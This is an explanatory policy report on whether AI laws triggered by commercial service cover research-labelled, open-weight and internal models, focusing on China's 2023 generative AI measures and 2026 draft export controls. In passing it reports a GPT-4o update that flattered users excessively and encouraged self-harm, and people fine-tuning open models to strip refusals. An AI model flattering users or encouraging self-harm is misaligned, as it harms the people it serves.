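# Whether AI rules triggered by commercial deployment miss research-labelled and open-weight releases

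## How AI laws decide when they apply

Laws on artificial intelligence work mainly by placing duties on developers, the companies and institutes that train AI models. A developer may have to test a model, publish a safety plan, report accidents or register with an authority. Each duty applies only after a particular event. In much of the law that China, the European Union and the United States have written or proposed since 2023, that event is commercial or public, such as a company offering a service or putting a product on the market.

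Much AI development involves neither selling a model nor offering it as a service. A university can publish a model for other researchers to download. A company can give a model away without running a service, or keep its best model in-house. Whether a law covers these models depends on how legislators wrote the conditions that trigger it.

### Trigger, threshold and exemption

A trigger is the act or fact that makes a legal duty apply, such as offering a service, publishing a model or starting to train one. A threshold is a minimum model or firm size below which the duty does not apply, even if the trigger has occurred. An exemption removes the duty from someone who would otherwise have it.

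Suppose a city requires a fire inspection when a hall that holds more than 100 people opens to the public, but exempts churches. A members' club with room for 500 needs no inspection because it never opens to the public. Repealing the exemption would extend the rule to churches but not to the club, and lowering the threshold to 50 people would not cover the club either. Similarly, a legislature that wants to cover an AI model its law has missed has to know which part of the law excluded it.

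The trigger also determines when a duty starts. MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation* describes US state bills that differ on this point, with some duties starting when a developer builds a system and others only once someone puts it to use. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, imposed duties at the earlier stage. According to LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, its reporting duties applied to companies that were developing very large models or showed an intent to do so.

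Legal writers often use the word "trigger" more loosely. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) sort AI laws by whether they apply because of a property of the model, a use of it or a property of the firm, and call all three triggers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was based on the amount of computation used to train a model. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, was based on use and would have required risk plans from businesses whose AI systems affected people's access to jobs, banking or health care. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer triggers based on the firm, and give the example of a developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. In the stricter sense of the word, their example contains both a trigger (doing that research) and a threshold (the billion dollars).

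They also point out that the law routinely relies on proxies. Nobody can measure in advance how much harm a model will do, so statutes use something measurable that tends to correlate with harm. LawAI warns that training compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that definitions stacked this way tend to drift from their purpose. Commercial supply is also a proxy for people's exposure to a product, and it works well only while most exposure comes through commerce.

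### Four routes into use

Training a model produces weights, the numerical parameters it has learned, which in practice are a very large file. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. For legal purposes, it is enough to distinguish four release routes.

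In a hosted service, the model file stays on the provider's computers, and users reach the model through an app, a website or a programming interface (API). The provider can check who its customers are, log what they do, block dangerous requests with separate filters, close accounts and swap the model for another. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes one such swap in April 2025. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Providers still see little of what customers build with their models, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Customers who can fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on their own examples)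 can also sometimes override its safeguards.

A developer can also give selected researchers, such as auditors or security testers, access before or instead of the public. If they work through the developer's own interface, the developer can enforce rules of use, monitor the work and revoke access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces this arrangement, called structured access, to Toby Shevlane. If the developer sends them the weights, it can rely only on a contract and their good behaviour. A developer can also use several of these routes in sequence. The Chinese company Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, first let vetted security partners test its model GLM-5.3 in controlled settings. It then offered broader access and an API, and published the weights only after it had completed its safety evaluations.

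A developer that uses a model only internally keeps full control of it and can switch it off at any time, but may choose to exercise that control lightly. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe companies that run versions built to comply with any request, and internal systems with permission to write code or launch training runs. Outsiders see almost nothing of this use, because an internal model generates none of the user complaints, press coverage or independent tests that a public product does. Internal use may also have no starting date, since staff can move gradually from trying a model out to depending on it.

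Open weights are weights that the developer publishes so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. The developer then loses the controls that come with hosting. Users run the model on their own machines, so the developer can't read logs of their activity or close their accounts. Filters are separate programs that users can leave out. Refusals are trained into the model itself, but users can remove them with fine-tuning, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have altered specifically to disable safeguards. The largest models need expensive hardware and some skill, so Tse and colleagues expect this kind of misuse mainly from well-resourced groups. However, one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else.

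Publication is also permanent. Removing the file from its host site makes the model harder to find, but every existing copy still works and its holder can pass it on. A corrected version helps only users who choose to install it. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI could not have done for that model what it did for GPT-4o. Even Hedlin (2026), who wants the United States to publish more such models, accepts in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that they have no "kill switch". Researchers are working on hidden marks that would let a developer trace copies of its model, and a licence that forbids certain uses gives the developer a legal claim against violators it can identify, but neither method recovers the copies.

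Releasing a model's weights openly is irreversible but not necessarily harmful. Open weights let outsiders audit a model, study its internals and run it on private data without sending that data to anyone, and a model that adds little to what is already freely available adds little risk. But because a release can't be undone, a duty to test or repair a model has to start before publication if the results are to affect the copies people download.

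### Why duties start at the market

European product law shows the usual pattern. DG GROW (2024), the European Commission's department for industry and the single market, explains that a firm makes a product available when it supplies it to distributors, consumers or other users in the Union as part of a commercial activity, whether free or for money. Placing a product on the market means making it available for the first time. EDANA's *The Implementation of the General Product Safety Regulation* (2026), a handbook for makers of nonwoven fabrics, reproduces Commission guidance that an offer made before the product is finished does not count as placing it on the market.

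Applying rules when a product goes on sale is sensible for toasters and toys. Before then, the product is unfinished and can hurt few people. Once it is on sale, an inspector can buy one and test it, and the seller is easy to find. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a medicine, once shipped, does not normally become riskier because of something its manufacturer does later, whereas a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. American law accordingly regulates medicines product by product and regulates much of finance firm by firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers resemble banks.

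Kwon and Casper argue that AI legislation has gaps because it took over product law's assumptions that development ends before deployment begins, that risk comes from use outside the firm, and that duties attach at market entry. None of these assumptions fits a model that never leaves the firm. For such a model, authorities often cannot demand the facts that would show that a law applies, such as how large the model is or what staff use it for, until they have shown that the law applies. Legislators could choose to start regulating before market entry, as other fields do. Drug companies submit trial protocols to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site at nuclear facilities.

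Online-content laws focus on what the public sees and reads, so they place duties on whoever runs the service, because that operator can filter, label or remove material. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), cloud-hosted agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, mostly come under the EU's data-protection regulation and its Digital Services Act, while product rules apply when a provider places an agent on the market as software. When a developer publishes a model's weights but runs no service, the operator is whoever downloads the model and builds a service on it, not the developer. That operator may be a small firm that knows little about how the developer trained the model.

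Both kinds of law tend to be lenient towards research. An experiment has no customers and its object is unfinished, so rules for products would burden laboratories without protecting many people. Kwon and Casper observe that a narrow exemption can discourage useful experiments, but a broad one invites firms to describe ordinary operations as research. A model that speeds up a company's own research is both an experiment and a working tool. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) argues that many usual activities of AI researchers, such as offering a system for download, could in principle count as market supply. So a research label, meaning a developer's statement in a licence or announcement that a model is for research, may have legal effect under one law and none under another.

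### Training compute

Thresholds for models are usually based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, may pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The California and New York laws set the threshold at 10^26.

A developer can estimate the figure before training begins. A language model takes in its training text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it first makes a prediction, at a cost of about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The training program then works out how to adjust each parameter, which costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, and Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study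 for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, give the estimate as:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 33 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^12 × 3.3×10^13, or about 2×10^26, operations. For "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of their network for each token, only the active parameters count. The formula ignores some of the computation that long texts require, but the error is small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8×10^25 operations, compared with 4.06×10^25 from a detailed calculation.

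The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the same formula for standard dense large language models. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error. It counts computation that produces private synthetic training data, for example, but not computation used only to evaluate the model.

Training compute is only loosely related to what a model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's 2024 model o1-mini, which would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047 yet outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It belonged to a family of models that improve when they spend more computation on each answer, and a count of training operations leaves out that extra computation. Erben and colleagues accept that the link between compute and capability has weakened, but they still consider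 training compute the best proxy available before release and would use it to identify the ten or twenty most advanced models. Training compute is also useful for research-labelled models because it stays the same whatever the developer calls the model or does with it.

### Three test cases

Laws that use different words are hard to compare in the abstract, so we apply each one to the same three invented examples.

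| Case | Developer | Training compute | What the developer does with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute release | A university institute without revenue | 2×10^26 operations | Publishes the weights for research use only |
| The company release | A firm with $200 million in yearly revenue | 3×10^26 operations | Publishes the weights under a permissive licence and runs no service |
| The internal model | A firm with $2 billion in yearly revenue | 3×10^26 operations | Uses the model only in-house and calls it research |

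All three models would still be above 10^26 if the estimates were 30% too high. If a law with a compute threshold at or below that level does not cover one of them, the reason must be its trigger, an exemption or a firm-size threshold.

The institute release is an extreme case with nearly everything commercial removed. It has no revenue, no service and no permission for business use. Its training run would occupy 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for about 58 days at 40% utilisation, so a government or a sponsor would probably have to lend the institute a very large computing centre. The company release comes from a business and lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the weights, but the firm still does nothing for the public beyond uploading them. The firm's revenue is modest for a developer of models this size, which matters where a law covers only large developers. The internal model belongs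 to a firm that is large by any measure and does not make the model available outside the company.

For each law, the question is which duties it imposes, on whom, and when. Who is bound and when matter as much as the duties themselves, because a law could exempt the company that publishes a model but bind the first start-up that offers it as a chatbot, months after thousands of other people have downloaded the weights.

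## China's 2023 rules on generative AI services for the public

China's main rule on chatbots and image generators is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies in July 2023, and they took effect that August. They rank below laws the legislature passes, but they bind companies and carry penalties.

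### A trigger based on services

Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in AGORA's translation, applies the Measures to the use of generative AI to provide the public in mainland China with services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content. The Measures do not apply to companies, universities, research institutes and similar bodies that develop or use the technology but have not provided such a service to the mainland public.

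This exclusion, often called a research exemption, depends on what an organisation does with a model. The type of organisation and a research label have no legal effect. The rules cover a university that puts a chatbot on its website for anyone to use, but not a company that uses a model only to draft its own contracts, even though that use is not research.

Article 22 defines a provider as an organisation or individual that uses generative AI to provide these services, including through programmable interfaces "and other means". A laboratory that sells access through an API can therefore be a provider even if its customers build the public-facing app. The Measures do not define "the public". In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng cite an expert opinion on the CAC's WeChat account that supports internal use and the supply of the technology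 between companies and institutions. That suggests a model sold to a bank for its own staff is outside the rules, though an opinion on a social media account is weak authority.

A provider is responsible for what its service generates. It has to sign agreements with registered users, label generated images and videos, handle complaints, and stop and report illegal content. Some duties also cover development. Article 7 requires lawful sources for training data and foundation models, the general models on which others build, and Article 8 requires clear rules for the people who label training data. A laboratory that trains a model this year and opens a chatbot next year will then be responsible for how it trained the model.

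Article 17 adds a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures don't define this phrase either. It comes from earlier internet rules aimed at forums, chat groups, live streaming and other channels through which people can spread opinions or organise. Providers had filed 748 services by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026) puts the total at 796 by the end of February 2026, and its *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) adds 72 for March and April.

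In practice, "filing" works much more like a licence than a notification. Sun and Zeng cite a report from September 2023 that eleven companies had completed their filings and "received approval" to open their services to the public. App stores help to enforce the system. Two weeks before the Measures took effect, one leading store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services because they lacked the permits needed to operate in China, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, an analysis by two lawyers (解 and 赵, 2023).

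A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out what a provider should test. According to the translation in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), the provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 types of risk, and at least 90% of the model's sampled answers must contain none of these risks. The 31 types include incitement to subvert the state, discrimination, intellectual property violations and invasion of privacy. There is no separate heading for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, so a model could pass with those abilities largely untested.

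### How development left the text

The CAC's first draft, from April 2023, seemed to go further. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, translated its Article 2 as covering both "the research, development, and use" of generative AI products and the provision of services to the public. On that reading, the rules would have applied to a laboratory as soon as it began developing a model.

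However, the Chinese sentence can also mean that the rules apply to those who develop or use generative AI products *in order to* serve the public. The rest of the draft fits this second reading better. It placed most duties on providers, which it defined as those offering services such as chat or image generation, and it required the security assessment before a provider served the public, not before training. So the final text may have done more to remove doubt about whether the rules covered laboratories than to remove duties the draft would have placed on them.

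Still, the doubt was a real problem for developers. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) write in *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released* that the agencies were following public comments when they excluded research and internal use. In their view, the change greatly reduced the compliance burden during model development and reassured companies that wanted to use generative AI to work more efficiently. Sun and Zeng trace several of the revisions to comments from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and from research institutes linked to the industry ministry. The official questions and answers, copied on the Fushun government's page *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, state that the rules regulate generative AI services, and list measures to encourage innovation in algorithms and chips.

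The agencies also relaxed duties that would have been hard for open-source developers to meet. Under the draft, a provider that found its model producing forbidden content had three months to prevent a repeat through retraining or similar methods. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* argues that this would have meant continually repairing old versions and could have led to too few open-source models. The final text requires providers to correct the problem but sets no deadline. It also requires a security assessment only for services that can influence public opinion, rather than for every public service as in the draft.

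### Publishing weights without a service

The Measures do not mention weights or open-source release. If a Chinese laboratory uploads a model's weights but offers no app, website or API, the more natural reading is that it is not a provider, because a provider's duties depend on a continuing relationship with users. A provider has to keep its service stable, restrict users who break the law and stop the generation of illegal content, and a laboratory can do none of this for a model on someone else's computer. Apart from penalties borrowed from other laws, the heaviest penalty in the Measures is an order to suspend the service, and such a laboratory would have no service to suspend.

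The opposite reading is also arguable. "Other means" is open-ended, and anyone can use a public download page. Chinese regulators also already treat some models that run on people's own devices as services. In July 2026 the CAC announced that seven generative AI services running on mobile phones had completed filing, according to that month's issue of *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree. But under the national standard, the provider of an on-device model should activate it through official channels, push security updates and keep safety logs. A phone maker can do these things, but a laboratory that publishes only the weights generally cannot. A laboratory that packages its weights in a ready-made app with automatic updates would be much closer to the phone maker's position.

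If the laboratory is not a provider, the duties fall on whoever downloads the model and builds a public service with it. A start-up that opens a chatbot in mainland China takes on all of them, including filing if the service can influence public opinion. Under Article 19, inspectors can ask about the sources of the training data and how the algorithm works. The national standard calls for random checks of each data source and bars any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". The start-up may struggle to comply, because only the laboratory is likely to have this information and the Measures do not require it to share it. The China Project noted in 2023 that the division of responsibility between companies that supply models and those that build applications was unsettled, and the text of the Measures still does not settle it.

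The laboratory may have duties under an older regulation, in effect since January 2023, on "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for technology that generates or alters text, voices, images and virtual scenes. The regulation binds "technical supporters" as well as service providers. 解, 任 and 周 (2026) explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey of Chinese AI rules, that both have to file their algorithms if they can influence public opinion. The regulation also requires a security assessment from those that supply models for generating or editing faces or voices. A laboratory that helps a company install its model looks like a technical supporter. It is much less clear that a laboratory is one if it publishes a file and never hears from the people who use it.

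Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports that the Supreme People's Court has adopted a fault-based approach to generative AI software, so a claimant has to show fault as well as harm. The official commentary adds that developers and providers owe a higher duty of care for more autonomous systems. A developer that carelessly published open weights might therefore be liable even if it never had to file the model. But liability comes only after the harm, and a claimant may find it hard to trace an injury to a laboratory when someone else has modified the model.

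The service rules affect many open models indirectly. The standard's 90% test applies to the model's output before any filtering, so a developer that wants to run a public chatbot has a reason to train acceptable behaviour into the weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, observes that Chinese models have some political discipline built into their weights at release. A laboratory that publishes weights and never plans to offer a service does not have to pass the test.

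### Filed models and labels

In a technical document of February 2024, TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, told providers that built on another company's foundation model to use one that had been filed. Such a rule would put pressure on laboratories, because an unfiled model would be of little use to Chinese companies. The national standard that grew out of the document, in force since November 2025, has no such requirement in its main provisions. It calls for providers to disclose which foundation model they use. The Measures require only that foundation models have "lawful sources". Officials reviewing a filing may still ask about the underlying model, but the written duty to use a filed one appears to be gone at national level.

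Companies still have good reasons to choose a filed model. If a company's application calls one through an API, the company can register the application with a local office and avoid the national process. About 530 applications had been registered this way by April 2026. Some subsidies also depend on filing. Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area's *2026年上半年人工智能"模型券"办事指南* (2026) offers to repay up to half of what an organisation spends on model services, to a maximum of 5 million yuan. The model service must be on file with the CAC, even if the customer runs the model on its own servers. It is unclear how these arrangements treat a start-up that downloads a filed model and retrains it, since the retrained version may behave quite differently from the one officials reviewed.

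The labelling rules are also tied to services. Under Article 12, providers must label generated content as the deep synthesis regulation requires. A separate regulation and a mandatory technical standard, both in effect since September 2025, require labels that people can see or hear and hidden labels in a file's metadata. These duties fall on companies that run internet services, including platforms that spread the content. A laboratory that only publishes weights does not have to build in a label. The deep synthesis regulation forbids anyone to remove or hide labels, but that ban does not apply to an image that never had one because its maker ran the model at home.

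### Rules that reach research

Other Chinese rules apply before any release. The most direct are trial measures on ethics review, which the science ministry and nine other bodies issued in 2023 and which cover universities, research institutes and companies. An organisation whose AI research touches on ethically sensitive areas must set up an ethics committee, and a project that needs review must obtain approval before it starts. Some work also needs a second review by outside experts, including developing algorithmic models that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes, and highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks.

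Here the research itself triggers review, so a model can be reviewed even if nobody outside the laboratory ever uses it. However, the organisation's own committee decides first, and whether a general language model counts as able to mobilise opinion is a matter of judgement. The list of work that needs outside review doesn't refer to training compute or the publication of weights.

The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026, and the January issue of Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) calls it a foundation for AI governance. The law's new article on AI commits the state to supporting basic research, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It instructs the government and does not require developers to test or file models. The law's older provisions apply to anyone who runs a computer network, so a laboratory has to secure its systems whether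 or not it offers a service. China's data and privacy laws likewise apply to personal information in the laboratory's training data.

Other texts are only guidance. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in September 2024, lists risks and recommends responses but creates no penalties. GB/T 45654-2025 is formally a recommended standard, as the "T" in its number indicates. In practice, it constrains companies that need to complete a filing much more than laboratories that do not.

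| Instrument | Status | What triggers it | Does it reach a laboratory that only publishes weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures | Binding | A generative AI service to the mainland public | Probably not |
| Deep synthesis regulation | Binding | An internet service using the technology, or technical support for one | Only if the laboratory supports a service |
| Labelling regulation | Binding | An internet service that generates or spreads content | No |
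| Ethics review measures | Binding | Research in sensitive areas | Yes, if the project is in such an area |
| Cybersecurity Law | Binding | Running a network | Yes, for the laboratory's own systems |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended, used in filing | A generative AI service | No |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Guidance | None | It creates no duty |

A general AI law could change this, but the government is still at the planning stage. The 2026 agenda of the State Council, China's cabinet, includes speeding up work on comprehensive AI legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). The legislature's plans for the year include research on the subject, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions*.

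The detailed proposals come from two scholars' drafts, neither of which has official standing. One is DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), written by a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and the other is AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024). A later version of the academy's Model Law proposed reducing or waiving liability for people who give away open-source AI, provided they had proper safety measures in place. That would protect developers from some claims without exempting open-source models from the law entirely.

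### The three test cases in China

If all three developers were in mainland China, their compute figures would make no difference, because none of these rules has a compute threshold. A start-up may have to file a small public chatbot even though a laboratory that publishes a model trained with 2×10^26 operations may not have to file anything.

The institute's release is probably outside the Interim Measures when it uploads the weights, whether the licence allows business use or only research. If the institute also lets the public try the model in a web browser, it is providing a service and the Measures would apply. Before publication, its main AI-specific duty is likely to be ethics review, if the project falls within a sensitive area.

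The same analysis applies to the company release, since the Measures don't distinguish between a firm and a university that do the same thing. Its permissive licence makes it more likely that someone will build a public service on the model. The first company to offer one in mainland China becomes a provider when it does so, even if many people have already downloaded the weights. A foreign company that serves only customers outside mainland China has no duties under the Measures. If the firm that released the model begins helping Chinese customers run it, the firm may become a technical supporter under the deep synthesis regulation.

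Models used only inside a company are the clearest example of what the rules leave out. Article 2 expressly excludes companies that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the public, and it sets no limit on how powerful the model is or how widely staff use it. The exclusion applies whether or not the company calls the work research. The company must still secure its network, and the project may be subject to ethics review.

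### Will the government restrict open weights?

Chinese officials can stop a release even where no published rule requires the developer to seek permission. Webster assumes the government could do so "through legal or other means", and infers that it did not see releasing recent models such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. He thinks the government has not decided how to balance openness and control. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. Article 3 of the Interim Measures contains the same tension, giving equal weight to development and security.

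Webster considers what might change officials' minds. He doubts they fear dissidents using open models, because Chinese platforms check users' identities and the best models can need hardware worth millions of dollars. Cyberattacks on China are a more plausible reason, but he argues that a new model matters only if attackers have the skill, computing power and motive to use it and could not already do the same damage without it. A demonstration that a model could help create a dangerous pathogen might alarm leaders, but they could respond by requiring developers to filter training data or strengthen refusals. He also suggests officials may feel they have time, because the leading Chinese open models are about six months behind the American ones and any unexpected danger would probably appear in the United States first.

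Others expect restrictions sooner. Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that China might conclude, as the United States has, that models with serious cyber and biological risks are too dangerous to release, especially openly. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) also suggests that limits may now be necessary. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) predicts more specifically that developers would release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. Cheung and Wang cite a legal scholar, Chen Bing, who proposed a similar scheme at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that developers may not publish, including any whose weights could help someone make biological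 or chemical weapons.

Cheung and Wang have good evidence that these ideas are circulating, but less evidence that the government has adopted them. They rely mostly on scholars and on a commentary account run by the state broadcaster, and they accept that the scheme has not reached legislation. Their strongest evidence from within the government is that the commerce ministry held meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limits on the most advanced models. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), those talks concerned access from abroad, a narrower question than whether anyone may publish weights at all. Cheung and Wang also say the government has favoured open models because they help China make up for its shortage of computing power, give its chipmakers something to optimise for, and let government and military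 users run models offline.

The two sides are closer than the word "clampdown" suggests. Webster expects limits if officials conclude that the risks outweigh the benefits and can't be reduced in other ways, and Cheung and Wang expect most open models to survive. They differ mainly on how far the government has already moved. Webster's point about timing seems the weakest part of his case. A six-month lag is only an average, and The Wire China notes that within a day of its release, Kimi K3 had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a leaderboard for one kind of coding. A warning from the United States may also come after a comparable Chinese model is public, too late for officials to recall it, though they could still stop later releases.

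Events since August support the idea of selective control. In October the government proposed export controls that cover large models. A few days later, an account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reads the proposal as a reminder that the government can cut off the supply, not as a decision to do so. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has since set its own safety conditions for publishing its most capable models. The 2023 Measures would be poorly suited to a formal restriction because they give the CAC no clear power to approve or refuse the publication of weights.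 Export law can apply to the transfer of the technology itself, whether or not there is a service to the mainland public.

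## China's 2026 draft export controls on large models

China's commerce and science ministries maintain a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or restricted. As the commerce ministry explained to reporters in July 2025, exporters may not transfer banned technologies, need a licence for restricted ones, and only have to register the contract for everything else. The catalogue dates from 2001 and covers far more than computing. In the 2025 revision, the ministries removed traditional Chinese building techniques from the banned list and added methods for making battery cathodes to the restricted list.

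On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry and a partner ministry proposed adding large AI models to the country's export controls. Their Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026) put 40 technologies out for public comment, 23 of them in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The draft would ban the export of 14 and restrict the export of the other 26. These licensing rules are still proposals, but the announcement also created a temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies, which took effect that day.

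Comments closed on 15 November. The announcement sets no date for the final catalogue, and registration continues until the revised version takes effect.

### Which models the draft covers

A large model can fall under the draft because of its size or standing, or because of its training data. According to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), which draws on Reuters, the tests of size and standing are:

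- training compute of 10^26 operations
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the global top ten in certain assessments.

Meeting one of these thresholds is probably enough for a model to be restricted. EconoTimes joins the three with "or", and 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), a report from a business news site, summarises the draft as restricting models above 2 trillion parameters, with no further condition. The evidence isn't quite conclusive, because 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster, gives the same figures as examples of measurable indicators and does not explain how they combine.

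The difference matters most for mixture-of-experts models. By the usual formula, training a model with 2 trillion total parameters, 50 billion of them active, on 30 trillion tokens takes 6 × 5×10^10 × 3×10^13, or 9×10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the 10^26 threshold. The draft restricts this model if meeting one test is enough and the ministries count total parameters. It does not if they count only active parameters or require a model to meet all three tests. A conventional model of the same size, with every parameter active, would pass the compute threshold after about 8 trillion tokens.

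The top-ten test can catch a capable model trained with too little compute to meet a compute threshold, but it is also the hardest test to apply. The assessments may concern performance, use or efficiency, and according to Reuters the draft does not specify which rankings qualify. A developer can test performance privately before release, but a model has no usage ranking if nobody outside the company has used it. Rankings also change from month to month. Under the ministry's October questions and answers, exporters have to judge for themselves whether the registration duty applies to their technology, so a laboratory near tenth place would have to guess whether it had to register.

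The data tests apply to models of any size. The draft would ban the export of large models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class in China's data-security law, and restrict the export of those trained on "important data", the class below. As 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) reports the wording, the ban covers models that "provide services" after training on core data. Read literally, this leaves out a model whose developer publishes the weights and never runs a service. The ministries probably did not intend this, since 玉渊谭天 explains the entry as covering any model whose training raises national data-security concerns, and they could easily remove the service condition from the final text.

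Other entries concern uses of AI. The draft would restrict AI agents above a certain level of performance, and ban the export of high-performance agents designed mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. It would also ban the export of AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict AI-assisted technology for finding software vulnerabilities. The strongest general-purpose models can do both without having been built for either. If officials applied the malicious-code entry to such models, it would ban their publication. The ministry's answers neither suggest that officials intend this nor rule it out.

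### Moving a model abroad

The ministry considers restricted technology exported only if it moves out of China. A Chinese company may therefore let foreign customers use a restricted model through an API, an app, a website or online software without a technology export licence, because the weights stay on the company's computers. Installing the same model locally abroad requires a licence, though the company may qualify for an easier procedure if it uses its own cloud there.

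This is close to the reverse of the 2023 Interim Measures, which apply when a company serves the public in mainland China.

| What the developer does | Interim Measures | Draft export catalogue, for a restricted model |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a chatbot to the public in mainland China | Covered | Not covered |
| Sells API access only to customers abroad | Not covered | Not covered |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Not covered | Licence needed |
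| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad, for customers there | Not covered | Licence needed, possibly automatic |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Probably not covered | Licence needed, probably automatic |
| Uses the model in-house in China | Not covered | Not covered |

The ministry also excludes "lightweight" deployment on local devices, which blurs the boundary because a phone that runs a model offline has the weights on it. Presumably officials regard a compressed model on a phone as a product, and the draft does not control products made with the listed technologies. The ministry has not explained how small a model must be to count as lightweight.

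Reuters reported that researchers at major Chinese laboratories were also unsure whether the rules cover training or running models on servers rented abroad from foreign companies. A laboratory that copies finished weights to such a server is plainly moving them out of China. If it trains the model there from the start, it is less clear what the laboratory exports, though it may have to send its training code.

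### First publication and later copies

The draft controls exclude models that developers have already open-sourced, while future open-source releases can qualify for automatic licences. 商务部's announcement excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-sourcing, academic papers or similar means. In its answers, the ministry separately lists the act of open-sourcing AI technology among the exports eligible for automatic licensing. 财新网 interprets the draft the same way. Some reports say that the controls exclude open-source models and others that these models qualify for automatic licences, and each is correct about one of the two cases.

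A laboratory that wants to publish a restricted model for the first time would need a licence before uploading the weights. Once the weights are lawfully public, other people can copy them across the border freely. A new version of the model would need its own licence, because its weights are not yet public. A Chinese company that downloads an open model and retrains it heavily would probably also need a licence before publishing the result, if the retrained model still meets one of the tests.

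The exclusion also gives developers an incentive to publish. A company needs an ordinary licence to install an unpublished model for a foreign bank. If it first publishes the weights under an automatic licence, the model is in the public domain, and the company could install it for the bank without another licence. The exclusion would not cover anything the company had kept back, such as its training code or data preparation methods.

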